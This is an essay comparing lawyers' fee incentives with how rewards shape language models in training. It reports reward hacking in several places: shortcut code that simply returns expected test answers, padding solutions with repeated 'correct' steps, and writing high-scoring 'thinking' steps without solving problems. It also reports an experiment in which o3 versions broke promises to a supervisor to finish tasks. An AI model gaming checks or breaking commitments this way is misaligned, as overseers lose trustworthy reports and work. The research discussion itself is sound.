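AI developers can apply the same idea wherever a program can check the result. For mathematics, DeepSeek told its model to put the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, the checker ran the model's code against a set of tests, so nobody had to read the reasoning in either case. The researchers hoped that leaving the reasoning ungraded would let the model find methods that people would not have taught it. Farquhar and colleagues feared losing discoveries of this kind, such as "Move 37".

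*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the first version of the model, R1-Zero, initially solved 15.6% of the problems in a difficult American high-school competition, with a single attempt at each. After training on checked answers, it solved 77.9%, a striking result for early 2025. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although the training did not reward it for doing so.

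DeepSeek's researchers also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and people cannot label enough steps by hand.
- A trained scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

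The first two reasons resemble the injured client's difficulty in judging legal work. The third applies equally to trained scorers of final answers, but would not apply to a program that could check steps reliably.

The researchers found process reward models good at choosing among finished attempts, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs, but thought the benefit in large-scale training was too small to justify the extra computation. They did not claim that such models could never work.

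Training on answers also had limits. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To reduce the mixing, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the model slightly less accurate. Smaller models had failed to improve under the same kind of training and tended to repeat themselves. DeepSeek had no reliable check for creative writing and other open-ended tasks, so it relied partly on examples for the model to imitate.

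### Whether results carry enough information

According to Lightman and colleagues, judging steps works better because a final score does not show where a mistake is. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that, under certain conditions, this disadvantage is much smaller than it seems.

The method starts with a collection of attempts, each with only a total score, and treats the total as the sum of unknown scores for the individual steps. It then finds a rule for scoring steps that makes these sums best fit the known totals. A developer can use that rule to fill in the missing step scores and train on them as if people had supplied them.

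The danger is that the rule will be wrong about individual steps in ways that cancel out in the totals. It might, for example, score an early step too high and a later one too low. But when many attempts reach the same situation by different routes and then continue differently, errors that cancel in one attempt show up in another. The proof makes this precise. With high probability, the rule's error in predicting the total score of a new way of working is at most a constant times:

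H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored attempts, |R| is the number of candidate rules, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage and is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the new way of working takes an action in a situation to how often the collected attempts took it there.

The result requires that the true scoring rule be among the candidates and that the collected attempts cover the situations that will arise under the new way of working. Even then, the claim that outcomes are no harder to learn from than steps leaves out factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. All else equal, a task with ten times as many steps could need a thousand times as many attempts for the same guarantee.

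Coverage is the hardest condition to meet in language models. Suppose a task has ten stages with two options at each, and the choices in the collected attempts were random. If only the current stage matters, each option appears in half of the attempts, so C is 2 for a new way of working that always makes the same choices. If the situation includes every earlier choice, there are 1,024 possible paths, and C is 1,024. The second case applies to a language model that writes one word or word-fragment at a time, because its situation is all the text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, in this setting, covering each step amounts to covering whole attempts. The theorem is therefore much less reassuring about language models than its headline suggests.

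It also assumes that the total score measures what the developer wants. The proof weakens the argument that steps are needed for efficient learning, but it does not address the worry, raised by Ought and by Farquhar and colleagues, that a system will game the measure.

Jia and colleagues also studied step scores that developers compute by finishing a task many times from a given point to estimate the chance of success. Suppose that chance is 0.5 before a step and 0.7 after it. They proved that rewarding the change, 0.2, leads to the same best behaviour as rewarding the final result, whereas rewarding the 0.7 can lead to worse behaviour.

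### Learning to check steps from results

Experiments published in September 2026 suggest that training only on outcomes can produce a good judge of steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* tested whether checkers rewarded only for predicting if an answer was right could find the first mistake in a solution, and scored them out of 100.

Training on only 3,200 solutions raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model with four billion parameters, from 60.3 to 85.2. A checker eighteen times its size, trained on step labels, scored 78.3. The gain depended on the model writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A related model gained 13.9 points when it did so and only 0.7 when it gave the verdict alone.

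The method failed with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which quickly got better at predicting whether answers were right, but whose ability to find mistakes peaked early and then declined. The researchers think it learned a shortcut, detecting that a solution was wrong without locating the mistake. A version of the model first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both tasks and kept those gains.

The researchers explain the difference with a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about which steps are correct:

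information about steps ≥ difficulty − error − slack

All four quantities are in bits. Difficulty is how uncertain the result is before the model reasons. Error reflects how often the final prediction is wrong, and slack is how uncertain the result would remain even if we knew which steps were correct. Suppose the result starts as an even bet, so the difficulty is 1 bit. If the model predicts the result correctly 90% of the time, the error is about 0.47 bits. In mathematics, correct steps almost guarantee a correct answer, so the slack is near zero and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. With a slack of 0.4 bits, that minimum falls to 0.13.

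The slack is larger for agents that search the web or use software, because they can fail by never taking a necessary action, even if every action they took was reasonable. Gains on those tasks were smaller. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's rate of finding the first mistake rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. Lawsuits probably have even more slack, since a lawyer can do everything right and still lose. This suggests, by inference from the bound, that verdicts would be a poor way to learn which legal steps were sound.

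### When clients can pay AI services by results

Clients who buy services done with AI face a choice of fees too. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, use principal-agent theory to work out when consulting firms should charge for results. In their model, the best contract follows this rule:

weight on results ÷ weight on inputs = noise in the cost measure ÷ noise in the results measure

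In the model, if the results measure has four times the noise (variance) of the cost measure, payment should depend four times as much on inputs, such as hours worked, as on results. When both measures are very noisy, a fixed fee is better, because variable pay would expose the consultant to risk while reflecting little about the work.

When consultants use AI inside their own firm, hours become a poorer measure of what the work cost, which makes hourly billing less suitable. When they install an AI agent in the client's business, the agent continuously records its accuracy and decisions, which makes results easier to measure.

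Even a client who knows exactly how much sales rose may not know whether the consultant's agent, a new product or a stronger economy caused the rise. Suppose the results measure has a noise of 4, of which 3 comes from imprecise measurement and 1 from doubt about the cause. Perfect records would reduce the noise only to 1. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos therefore conclude that paying purely by results works only when the client can both measure a result and attribute it to the service. Where other causes also affect the result, they expect contracts that pay for both inputs and results to be permanent.

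They support this with a formal model and a comparison with the published practices of five firms. They say the comparison makes the framework plausible but does not validate it. One of the five is Accenture, whose executives took part in informal discussions that helped inspire the work. Accenture has also given money to the Stanford laboratory where Brynjolfsson works, though it did not commission the study or have a right to review it.

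It is often easier to tell what caused a good result in training than in business. DeepSeek's algorithm compared sixteen attempts at the same question, so an easy question did not make any one attempt look better than the rest. A company that installs an AI agent usually cannot rerun the same year without it to see what difference the agent made.

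## The case that lawyers are a poor guide to AI

Research on legal fees assumes that lawyers want money and would rather do other things than work unpaid. A model in training does not earn money or get tired. If the findings about lawyers depend on those human traits, developers may learn little from them, however closely a training reward resembles a fee in form.

Much of the sceptical case comes from *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt. Principals usually steer human agents through their self-interest, with a share of the profits or the threat of a penalty. Kolt considers self-interest "arguably absent" in AI agents, so a bonus would give them no reason to do better. Building it in could backfire, because an AI agent with its own money to protect would have a conflict of interest with its user. He also thinks incentives often address the wrong problem. They are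 meant to discourage disloyalty, such as a chief executive getting rich at the shareholders' expense, but a customer service system that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation usually does so through incompetence.

These objections apply most directly to AI agents that are already deployed. A training reward changes the system itself, so it does not need to appeal to anyone's self-interest, and it can also make the system more competent. This answers part of Kolt's case, but it also means that a reward works quite differently from a fee.

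### Reward as payment and reward as selection

A fee affects a lawyer's work only because the lawyer expects it. A surprise bonus sent after a case has closed cannot have changed how the lawyer handled that case. A training reward, by contrast, always comes after the attempt and works by making the behaviour that led to it more common. In this respect it is a form of selection, closer to breeding animals than to hiring staff.

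In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner describes a person training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing came before it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot was not thinking about the button, so the press does not strengthen thoughts about it. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to want someone to press it.

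Turner argued that selecting for reward need not eventually produce a system that seeks reward. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but the animals it produced do not aim to pass them on. Selection also favours everything that goes along with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for earning reward.

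Even if these arguments are right, AI systems could still hack their rewards. Turner later distinguished between pursuing a high score for its own sake and finding an unintended way to score well, such as writing a program that simply returns the expected answer to each test. Training can reinforce that trick even in a system that doesn't pursue a high score for its own sake. He also withdrew one of his original arguments, that a system would learn about reward too late for training to build on the idea. Language models are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins.

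Recent experiments suggest that some models do come to act on beliefs about what earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are reversed. The researchers gave the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may infer that everyone else wants it too.

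Each copy was then given a programming task that made it choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late version's conduct depended heavily on what it had read about the grader, much as a lawyer's conduct can depend on the fee agreement.

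The experiment does not show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The evidence also comes from coding tasks, and the released version of o3 may behave differently. The evidence still weakens the case that lawyers are a poor guide to AI, because rewards work by selection, which can produce a system that treats the reward rather like a payment.

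### The assumptions behind the fee models

Models of legal fees also rest on assumptions about lawyers' lives and the market they work in. The comparisons with AI training below are inferences from how training works, except those attributed to Kolt.

The most important assumption is that effort costs the lawyer something. In Johnson's model, a self-interested lawyer with a one-third share stops early, at B′(h) = 3w, because each hour has a cost, w. An AI model in training loses nothing by doing extra work, so w is zero and the stopping rule becomes B′(h) = 0. The AI model then works until more effort adds nothing, whatever the size of its share. Instead of settling early, it would be expected to work longer than the developer, who pays for the computing, would want. Early stopping can return if the developer penalizes length, for example by subtracting a little reward for each token, the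 fragment of text in which a language model reads and writes.

When a lawyer spends an hour on a case, much of the cost is the fee another client would have paid for that hour. A model in training gives up no better-paid work, and a developer can run many attempts at once. The closest parallel is a single attempt with a length limit, where work on one part of the task leaves less room for the others, as in economists' multitask models.

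Lawyers may also dislike risk. A lawyer with rent to pay might prefer a certain $30,000 to an even chance of $70,000 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $35,000 on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the option with the higher average reward, so it would favour the gamble. A developer who wants a cautious system has to build the caution into the reward, for instance by making the penalty for failure larger than the reward for success.

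Reputation restrains lawyers who hope for more work. Kolt points out that AI agents may be indifferent to a bad reputation, and that it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them. A developer can discard a version of a model that behaves badly and keep a better one, but this again relies on selection, and it works only on misconduct that the developer notices.

Professional duty is harder to classify. The law forbids agents to help their principal's opponent or exploit the principal's secrets, and Johnson expected ethics and pride to restrain lawyers' self-interest. Kolt suggests that translating this duty of loyalty into AI is, on some level, the alignment problem itself, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Developers do train models to be honest, but often with rewards, so the same process can create both the temptation and the restraint. In the promise-breaking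 experiment, the late version mostly kept its promises when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and mostly broke them otherwise. Because that version had no safety training, the result does not show how well such training works.

Clients also choose their lawyers, and lawyers choose their cases. In Choi's example, a client who offers a flat $1,000 finds lawyers only for cheap lawsuits. A model cannot turn down a training task or leave for a developer with better rewards. Findings about which lawyers accept which fees therefore don't apply directly to training, though they may matter to customers choosing between finished AI services.

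### Whether anyone works under process-based supervision

In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that no human working relationship resembles this form of training, now also known as MONA. In it, an overseer scores a proposed step without seeing what it leads to. Byrnes accepts that this solves a real problem, because training will not reward a system for small, unnoticed grabs for power that happen to improve its results. But he argues that the reality is much stranger than the employee people picture, who does not care about the project.

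He asks the reader to imagine writing an email while certain that the world will end just before it goes out. The boss will then judge whether sending it would have been a good idea. The world does not end, but the writer is just as certain about the next email. Real employees never work like this. Even lazy or corrupt ones know the recipient may reply and they will have to face the boss next week.

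Byrnes expects such a system to achieve little, because the overseer lacks the knowledge the system has built up during the project. For example, a system designing an aeroplane might propose asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. Only someone who knew the design well could tell that this was the one useful step among a thousand similar ones. His pessimism concerns a particular kind of future AI, and he warns that it might not apply to language models.

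Item-by-item review of legal bills looks like a counterexample to his claim about human work. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people do it. Nine experts decided which of 492 entries on 50 invoices broke standard billing rules, which covered such things as late invoices, unrelated tasks lumped into one entry, unauthorised work, and limits on expenses and hours. Other reviewers then judged invoices from the same set. Experienced lawyers, the most accurate group, correctly decided whether to approve or dispute an invoice 72% of the time. On single entries, the best group scored 43% on a measure that combines the share of violations caught with the share of objections that were correct. The best AI models scored 92% on invoices and 81% on entries, though the researchers work for Onit, a vendor in this field.

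Reviewers of this kind check whether the rules allow an entry, which is much easier than judging whether it was a wise step in the case. They also see the entry after the lawyer has done the work, when they may know how it turned out. They still score poorly, which makes Byrnes's worry about overseers more plausible.

American bankruptcy courts come closer to process-based supervision, because they decide which of a lawyer's services deserve payment. In one case, a law firm asked for $130,656.50 for representing a bankrupt man for eleven months. The bankruptcy court went through the work category by category and allowed $19,409, a cut of 85%, mainly because much of the work had brought no identifiable benefit. On appeal, Judge Prado (2015) rejected this use of hindsight in *In re Woerner*. He wrote that courts should ask whether a service was reasonably likely to help when the lawyer performed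 it, so a lawyer can be paid for a "good gamble" that failed.

An overseer using MONA applies nearly the same standard, so people do sometimes judge steps by their prospects. But each step a bankruptcy lawyer takes can still affect the lawyer later. A failed motion creates more work next month and may annoy a client who would otherwise have recommended the firm. Under MONA, nothing that happens later changes the credit for an earlier step. The legal comparison can help developers think about how to grade steps and how reliable the graders will be, but Byrnes is right that it offers little guidance on how a worker behaves when only the next grade matters.

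### What contracts and rewards leave out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield defend the comparison by arguing that contracts and rewards both leave a gap between what a principal specifies and what the principal wants. They think the economics of that gap carries over to AI, and their argument does not depend on the worker's tastes. Kolt accepts this much, despite his doubts about incentives. For example, an AI agent running an online shop might make a healthy profit, which is easy to measure, by using dubious practices that are much harder to measure.

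Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are mainly interested in how people cope when a contract leaves terms out. Law and custom supply many of the missing terms, so a client need not write down that the lawyer must not forge a receipt. A reward for passing a set of tests comes with no unwritten terms. They propose research on building AI that can fill in missing terms as people do. Until developers succeed, missing terms could do more damage in training AI than in hiring a lawyer.

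A gap can distort behaviour even when nobody means to exploit it or deceive anyone. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on training language models, describes a model that is rewarded for correct answers and also for presenting its answers in a box. If the problems are too hard for the model, it can earn only the reward for boxes, so training soon pushes that score to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero.

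Simple arithmetic shows how quickly selection can favour a shortcut. Suppose a developer uses the method from Uesato and colleagues' early experiment, in which a program discards the failed attempts and the model learns to imitate the rest. The model tries an honest solution in 90% of its attempts at a programming task, and these pass the tests 30% of the time. In the other 10%, it uses a shortcut that passes 90% of the time. If the retrained model reproduces the mix of attempts that passed, each round of training has this effect:

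new odds of a shortcut = old odds × (0.9 ÷ 0.3)

The odds that an attempt uses the shortcut triple each round, from 1:9 to 1:3, 1:1, 3:1 and 9:1, so after four rounds the share of attempts that use it has risen from 10% to 90%. A lawyer who noticed that shortcuts paid three times as often might also use them more, but would do so by choice.

Selection cannot reinforce a shortcut that the model never tries, however highly the shortcut would have scored. A lawyer choosing how to act can find a loophole just by reading the fee agreement. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model with beliefs about its grader may sometimes be able to do something similar.

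### A test for the parallel

These arguments suggest a test for deciding which findings about lawyers should apply to AI. The test is an inference, and none of the works named here proposes it. The question is whether the fee would still favour a distortion if the lawyer did not mind effort or risk and there were no other clients or competing firms. If it would, the distortion follows from what the payer measures, and a similar reward should produce it in AI systems. If it would not, the distortion follows from human tastes or from the market for lawyers, and the parallel is doubtful.

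| Distortion or pattern in legal fees | Where it comes from | Should AI systems show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra hours under an hourly fee | The measure, because payment rises with hours | Yes, if the score rises with length or number of steps |
| No gain from a larger recovery once the fee reaches a cap | The measure, because payment stops rising | Yes, if the score has a maximum that falls short of what the developer wants |
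| Early settlement under a one-third share | The lawyer's cost of effort | Only if the developer charges for length |
| Contingent fees that stay near a third when cases become quicker | Custom and weak competition | No |

Skimping under a flat fee is only partly a guide to AI. A fixed sum gives nobody a reason to do more than the payer checks, but the pressure to do less comes from wanting to save effort. AI systems should therefore skimp mainly where doing less also makes a passing score more likely.

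Experiments could still contradict these predictions. If AI systems rewarded only for results, with no penalty for length, regularly stopped too soon, something other than the burden of effort would have to explain it.

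## Padding and delay when time or steps are paid for

If rewarding the amount of work causes padding, lawyers paid by the hour should pad their work, and so should AI systems whose reward grows with the number of steps they take. Most of the evidence about lawyers is indirect, because outsiders can rarely tell a useful hour from a wasted one. AI researchers can test for padding more directly by changing the reward and seeing what the model does.

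### Later settlements where judges count hours

Some American judges set the lawyers' fee in a class action by the lodestar, while others award a percentage of the recovery. *The Impact of Attorney Compensation on the Timing of Settlements* (Helland and Klick, 2006) uses this difference to study delay in 407 class actions that ended between July 1992 and June 1994 in four federal district courts.

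They started from a 1992 model by the economist Kathryn Spier, in which negotiating costs money. Settlements in that model are common early on, become rarer as the months pass, and jump just before the trial. A lawyer on a percentage fee should follow this pattern. Under the lodestar, however, negotiating earns money, as long as the court's hourly rate is higher than what the lawyer could earn elsewhere. The lawyer then gains by waiting, but only until the trial date, because a lawyer who loses at trial receives nothing. If S is the fee built up so far, L is what the trial would add, and p is the chance of winning, a trial is worth the risk only when:

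p × (S + L) > S

If the chance of winning is even, going to trial pays the lawyer more on average only when the trial would add more to the fee than the lawyer has already built up. That would be unusual, since trials in the data lasted 9.5 days on average and settlement negotiations lasted 896 days. A lawyer who had built up $800,000 and could add $100,000 at trial would be giving up a safe $800,000 for an average of $450,000. The most profitable plan is to settle just before the trial. The lawyer then has little reason to hold out for a better offer, because the fee does not depend on the settlement amount.

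Helland and Klick could not observe which fee each lawyer expected, so they used the habits of the local court office, measured by the share of its cases in which it had used the lodestar. Where that share was low, settlement became less likely as the trial approached, as Spier's model predicts. Greater use of the lodestar weakened the pattern. In their main estimate, one more month before the trial changes the logarithm of the settlement rate by:

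0.087 − 0.156 × lodestar share

For an office that never used the lodestar, each extra month remaining before trial raises the settlement rate by about 9%. This effect shrinks as the lodestar's share rises, and at 59%, the highest share for any office in the data, the settlement rate barely depends on how far away the trial is. The study therefore shows that early settlement was less common where the lodestar was more common. For an office that always used the lodestar, each extra month would lower the rate by about 7%, which is the delay that the theory predicts, but this figure is a projection beyond the data.

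The main result is also statistically weak, since chance alone would produce one as strong nearly one time in ten. In a second test, which gave firmer support, greater use of the lodestar went with fewer settlements in cases within a year of trial and more settlements in cases within six months of it. Still, most of the cases came from a handful of court offices that were not chosen at random.

Helland and Klick call the delay wasteful, but they measured when cases settled and not how much class members received, so lawyers may have spent some of the extra months on useful work. They also cite a study by Eisenberg and Miller of class action settlements from 1993 to 2002, which found that lodestar calculations had little effect on the fees courts awarded. If that was also true of these four courts, lawyers had less to gain by waiting than the theory assumes.

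### Extra hours in the largest settlements

Even a percentage fee can reward lawyers for extra hours if the judge uses hours to decide whether the percentage is fair. Choi, Erickson and Pritchard (2019), in *Working Hard or Making Work?*, studied this in 1,719 securities class actions filed in federal courts between 2005 and 2016. (This is Stephen Choi of New York University, not the Choi who defended hourly billing as a form of monitoring.) The top tenth of settlements averaged $295.5 million, with an average lawyers' fee of $39.5 million. The rest averaged $11 million, with an average fee of $2.7 million.

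Judges almost never award more than a third of the settlement, however many hours the lawyers report. In an $11 million settlement, a third is about $3.7 million, or 7,300 hours at $500 an hour, and further hours add nothing to the fee. In a $295.5 million settlement, lawyers could report nearly 200,000 hours at the same rate before reaching the limit. Lawyers in the largest cases can therefore expect payment for almost any amount of work they can justify. They may build a stronger case ("working hard") or add duplicate and unnecessary tasks ("making work").

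To tell these apart, the researchers compared cases led by one law firm with cases led by several. They assumed that the number of lead firms depends mostly on relationships among firms and investors rather than on what the case needs. After they controlled for other features of the cases, multiple lead firms were associated with 4,100 more hours overall and 28,900 more in the high-stakes cases. At $500 an hour, the larger figure would add about $14.5 million to the lodestar.

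The draft also used the Supreme Court's *Halliburton II* decision, which let defendants argue, before a judge had approved the case as a class action, that the alleged misstatement had not moved the share price. The decision created more work for every plaintiff's lawyer, but it also gave an excuse to firms that wanted to report more hours. Choi and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period, and found that hours rose significantly after the decision in cases with several lead firms.

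The published article, *Working Hard or Making Work?* (Choi, Erickson and Pritchard, 2020), adds a measure of efficiency, the number of hours per entry in the court's record of the case. Lawyers in the largest cases with several lead firms reported more hours per entry. The article also found that courts were more likely to reject or change fee requests in the largest settlements. The researchers conjecture that this scrutiny encourages lawyers to bill more hours, because a high total makes a large fee look earned.

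The pattern is consistent with lawyers creating unnecessary work, but it doesn't prove that they did. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell whether any particular hour was unnecessary, and that the largest cases may differ in ways their data missed. For example, investors might bring in a second firm because a case is unusually difficult. Two firms also have to spend time coordinating, even if neither is padding its hours.

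The conjecture about scrutiny in class actions may have a parallel in AI. A developer who treats long reasoning as a sign of careful work could encourage length without meaning to. This comparison is an inference, since neither version of *Working Hard or Making Work?* discusses AI.

### Trial fees in Detroit

In 1985, the chief judges of the courts in Detroit and surrounding Wayne County changed what assigned counsel earned in criminal cases. Kritzer (1987), in *Fee Arrangements and Negotiation*, describes the change from a report in the *National Law Journal*:

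| Work | Old fee | New fee |
|---|---|---|
| Day of trial | $300 | $150 |
| Appearing with a client who pleads guilty | $100 | $150 |

Under the old schedule, a lawyer earned $200 more from a one-day trial than from a guilty plea. Under the new one, the two paid the same, although a second day of trial still added $150. One judge had noticed more non-jury trials and suspected that lawyers were choosing needless trials because the $300 was easy to earn. A spokesperson for a lawyers' group that opposed the change admitted that lawyers sometimes went to trial when a guilty plea might have been better, but partly blamed the county prosecutor's approach to plea bargaining.

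The episode is useful because both sides agreed that some unnecessary trials took place. It doesn't show how many, or whether the fee caused them, because Kritzer doesn't report the number of trials before and after the change. The new schedule also created the opposite risk. Once a plea paid as much as a day in court, a lawyer short of time could earn more per hour by advising clients to plead guilty, including some with a good defence.

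Kritzer thinks that a lawyer who faces a choice with no clearly right answer will tend to pick the option that pays better, and may sincerely believe in it. If this is correct, lawyers can pad their work without planning to, which makes them somewhat more like AI systems whose behaviour was selected by training.

Other payers have stopped paying for time. According to *Greed Ignorance and Overbilling*, Los Angeles County replaced hourly fees with flat fees after overbilling in death penalty cases in 1993. In South Carolina, assigned counsel reported fewer hours after a flat fee replaced hourly pay, though this could mean less padding, less useful work or both.

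### What lawyers admit about their bills

Often only the lawyer knows how long a task took, so researchers have also asked lawyers directly. Ross (2007), in *How Widespread Is Unethical Billing?*, describes surveys he conducted in 1991, 1995 and 2007. In the 2007 survey, 82% of respondents billed mainly by time.

*Gross Profits?* (Lerman, 1994) reports the first survey, which Ross sent to 500 lawyers in private practice. Of the 272 who replied, about half said they had billed two clients for the same time, mostly "rarely" or "occasionally". For example, a lawyer might work on one client's case while flying somewhere for another, and bill both for the time. Only 7.3% of respondents believed that other lawyers never padded their hours, and 12.3% thought they did so frequently.

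The later surveys asked about unnecessary work as well. Trusted Advisor's *Dewey, Cheatham and Howe* quotes these figures from the *Wall Street Journal*'s law blog:

| Answer | 1995–96 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had sometimes done unnecessary work to raise billable hours | 40.3% | 54.6% |
| Had billed two clients for the same time | 23% | 34.7% |
| Considered such double billing unethical | 64.7% | 51.8% |

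In each survey, about two thirds of respondents said they had specific knowledge of bill padding. The share of lawyers who pad their bills could be lower, since many lawyers in a large firm could know about the same colleague.

The 2007 survey deserves the least confidence. Ross sent it to 5,000 randomly chosen lawyers, but only 251 (5%) replied, a number that Sequence Inc.'s *Survey Considers Downside of Time-Based Billing* (2007) called "a bit thin". Self-selection is a bigger problem than the small sample. About 137 lawyers admitted unnecessary work, so the true share among all 5,000 could be anywhere from under 3%, if none of the lawyers who ignored the survey had done any, to almost 98%, if all of them had. Lawyers angry about padding may have been more eager to answer, and those who padded less eager, so the direction of the error is unclear.

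The wording of the question also matters. Trusted Advisor's quotation describes lawyers who did unnecessary tasks just to increase their hours. In Sequence Inc.'s milder description of the same result, lawyers said that the prospect of billing more time sometimes influenced what they did, which a lawyer could say after one extra round of proofreading.

Vlady (2025), in *Cost Accounting for Law Firms*, cites an analysis by Wolters Kluwer's ELM Solutions, which found that 21% of lawyers had rounded their time up to the next half hour or hour in 2015. ELM Solutions sells billing software to corporate legal departments, so it has a commercial interest in showing that bills are inflated. A lawyer who rounds each of four three-minute phone calls up to a quarter of an hour bills an hour for twelve minutes of work.

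Lerman collected confidential accounts from people who worked in law firms. One paralegal at a large New York firm received a bonus based on the hours he recorded. He was told to record eight hours whenever he came in on a weekend, even if there was nothing to do. Lerman warned that she had spoken to very few people and had not chosen them at random, so her accounts show how firms can encourage padding but not how common it is.

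None of the surveys can show that hourly fees cause more misconduct than other fees, because most of the lawyers billed by the hour. *The Pressures of Billable Hours* (Parker and Ruschena, 2011) cites a later review in which Kritzer concluded that fees may affect the kind of misconduct lawyers commit, but not how likely they are to commit it. Parker and Ruschena likewise trace much of the pressure to how firms judge and promote their lawyers, which would continue under another type of fee.

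This only partly weakens the comparison with AI. Kritzer accepts that fees affect the kind of misconduct, and a developer who wants to know what a reward will distort needs to know which kind it encourages. But his conclusion gives developers reason not to expect a different reward to make a system better behaved overall.

### When each correct step earns a reward

Adding up the scores of a model's steps rewards length, much as an hourly fee does. Suppose a process reward model gives each correct step 0.9. A five-step solution earns 4.5, and a ten-step solution earns 9. Five extra steps that merely repeat earlier ones are still correct, so they double the model's reward without bringing it any closer to the answer.

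In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, rewarding them for correct final answers and for high scores from trained reward models. The reward models were good at choosing among finished solutions, but adding their scores in training sometimes left the language models worse at mathematics than rewarding correct answers alone. With some of the reward models, the language model learned to get high scores by repeating correct but unnecessary steps.

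The padding appeared even though correct answers also earned a reward. That reward does not discourage padding unless the padding makes the answer wrong, just as a lawyer can win a case and still overcharge for it.

Gao and colleagues tried two repairs that cap the total reward. The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.7, a step scored 0.9 gets zero and a step scored 0.4 loses 0.3, so extra good steps do not raise the total. The second, delta, uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, an idea related to potential-based shaping. If ten steps in a row score 0.9, the differences are zero and the total stays at 0.9. With the repairs, training improved every model they tested.

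Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed the practice of adding up step scores. They replaced the sum of future step scores with the lowest of them, so a chain of reasoning scores only as high as its worst step. When they trained models with the usual sum, training collapsed almost at once. In one failure, a model wrote "thinking" steps, which the scorer rated highly, without solving the problem. Models trained with the lowest score instead reached about the same accuracy as models trained on checked answers, in about 30% as many training steps.

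A small example shows how the choice of rule changes what pays. Suppose a solution has four steps scored 0.9 and one difficult step scored 0.4:

| Solution | Sum | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five steps | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| Five useless steps added, each scored 0.9 | 8.5 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| Difficult step left out | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

Rewarding the average step score does not fully prevent padding, because a model can raise the average by adding steps that score above it. This may help explain why Palandye and colleagues' process-only model so often repeated itself. They rewarded it for the share of its steps that matched a reference, so if the scoring counted repeated steps as matches, the model could raise that share by repeating a correct calculation, even if its wrong steps remained.

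Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step removes the gain from padding but rewards leaving out the difficult step. Cheng and colleagues also saw such failures, in answers with hardly any steps. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the training problems reduced the remaining reward hacking and produced their most accurate model, because a solution missing a crucial step usually gets the answer wrong.

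These reward models judge whether a step is correct, so a correct step still counts as correct when it is repeated. A developer could also have the grader score how much each step improves the chance of success, which would give a repeated step a score close to zero. Similarly, a reviewer of legal bills can check whether the work was done or whether the case needed it.

### Longer answers without payment for length

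Models rewarded for correct answers, such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, can also write longer solutions as training continues. If the extra length were padding, it would be evidence against the idea that padding comes from rewarding the amount of work.

Some of the growth was probably useful rechecking. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found another cause in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. DeepSeek's algorithm scores each attempt against others at the same problem, and in its published form it also divides the effect of each attempt by the attempt's length:

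effect on each token = attempt's score relative to the group ÷ number of tokens

Suppose two wrong attempts both have a relative score of −1. If the first is 100 tokens long, training pushes against each token with a strength of 0.01. If the second is 1,000 tokens long, the strength is only 0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so the long ones become more common. The effect is reversed for correct answers, where training favours shorter ones.

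Liu and colleagues found that this bias lengthened answers, especially wrong ones. When they removed the division by length and a second adjustment that gave some questions more weight than others, the models used fewer tokens and reasoned roughly as well.

The extra length in wrong answers was wasteful, but it did not raise the model's reward. It came from how the algorithm turned rewards into changes in the model, and a lawyer's fee has no equivalent step. A developer who sees answers getting longer therefore cannot assume that the reward favors padding. The developer could test this by changing only the rule for combining step scores and checking whether the useless steps disappear. Cheng and colleagues made nearly that comparison, and adding up the step scores did far worse than using the lowest one.

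### Overcharging by companies that sell AI

Customers who use a language model over the internet usually pay the provider for each token. The provider is the closest counterpart to a lawyer who bills by the hour, because it earns money from a count that only it can see. The trained model does not receive the payment, and the provider could overcharge without the model doing anything wrong.

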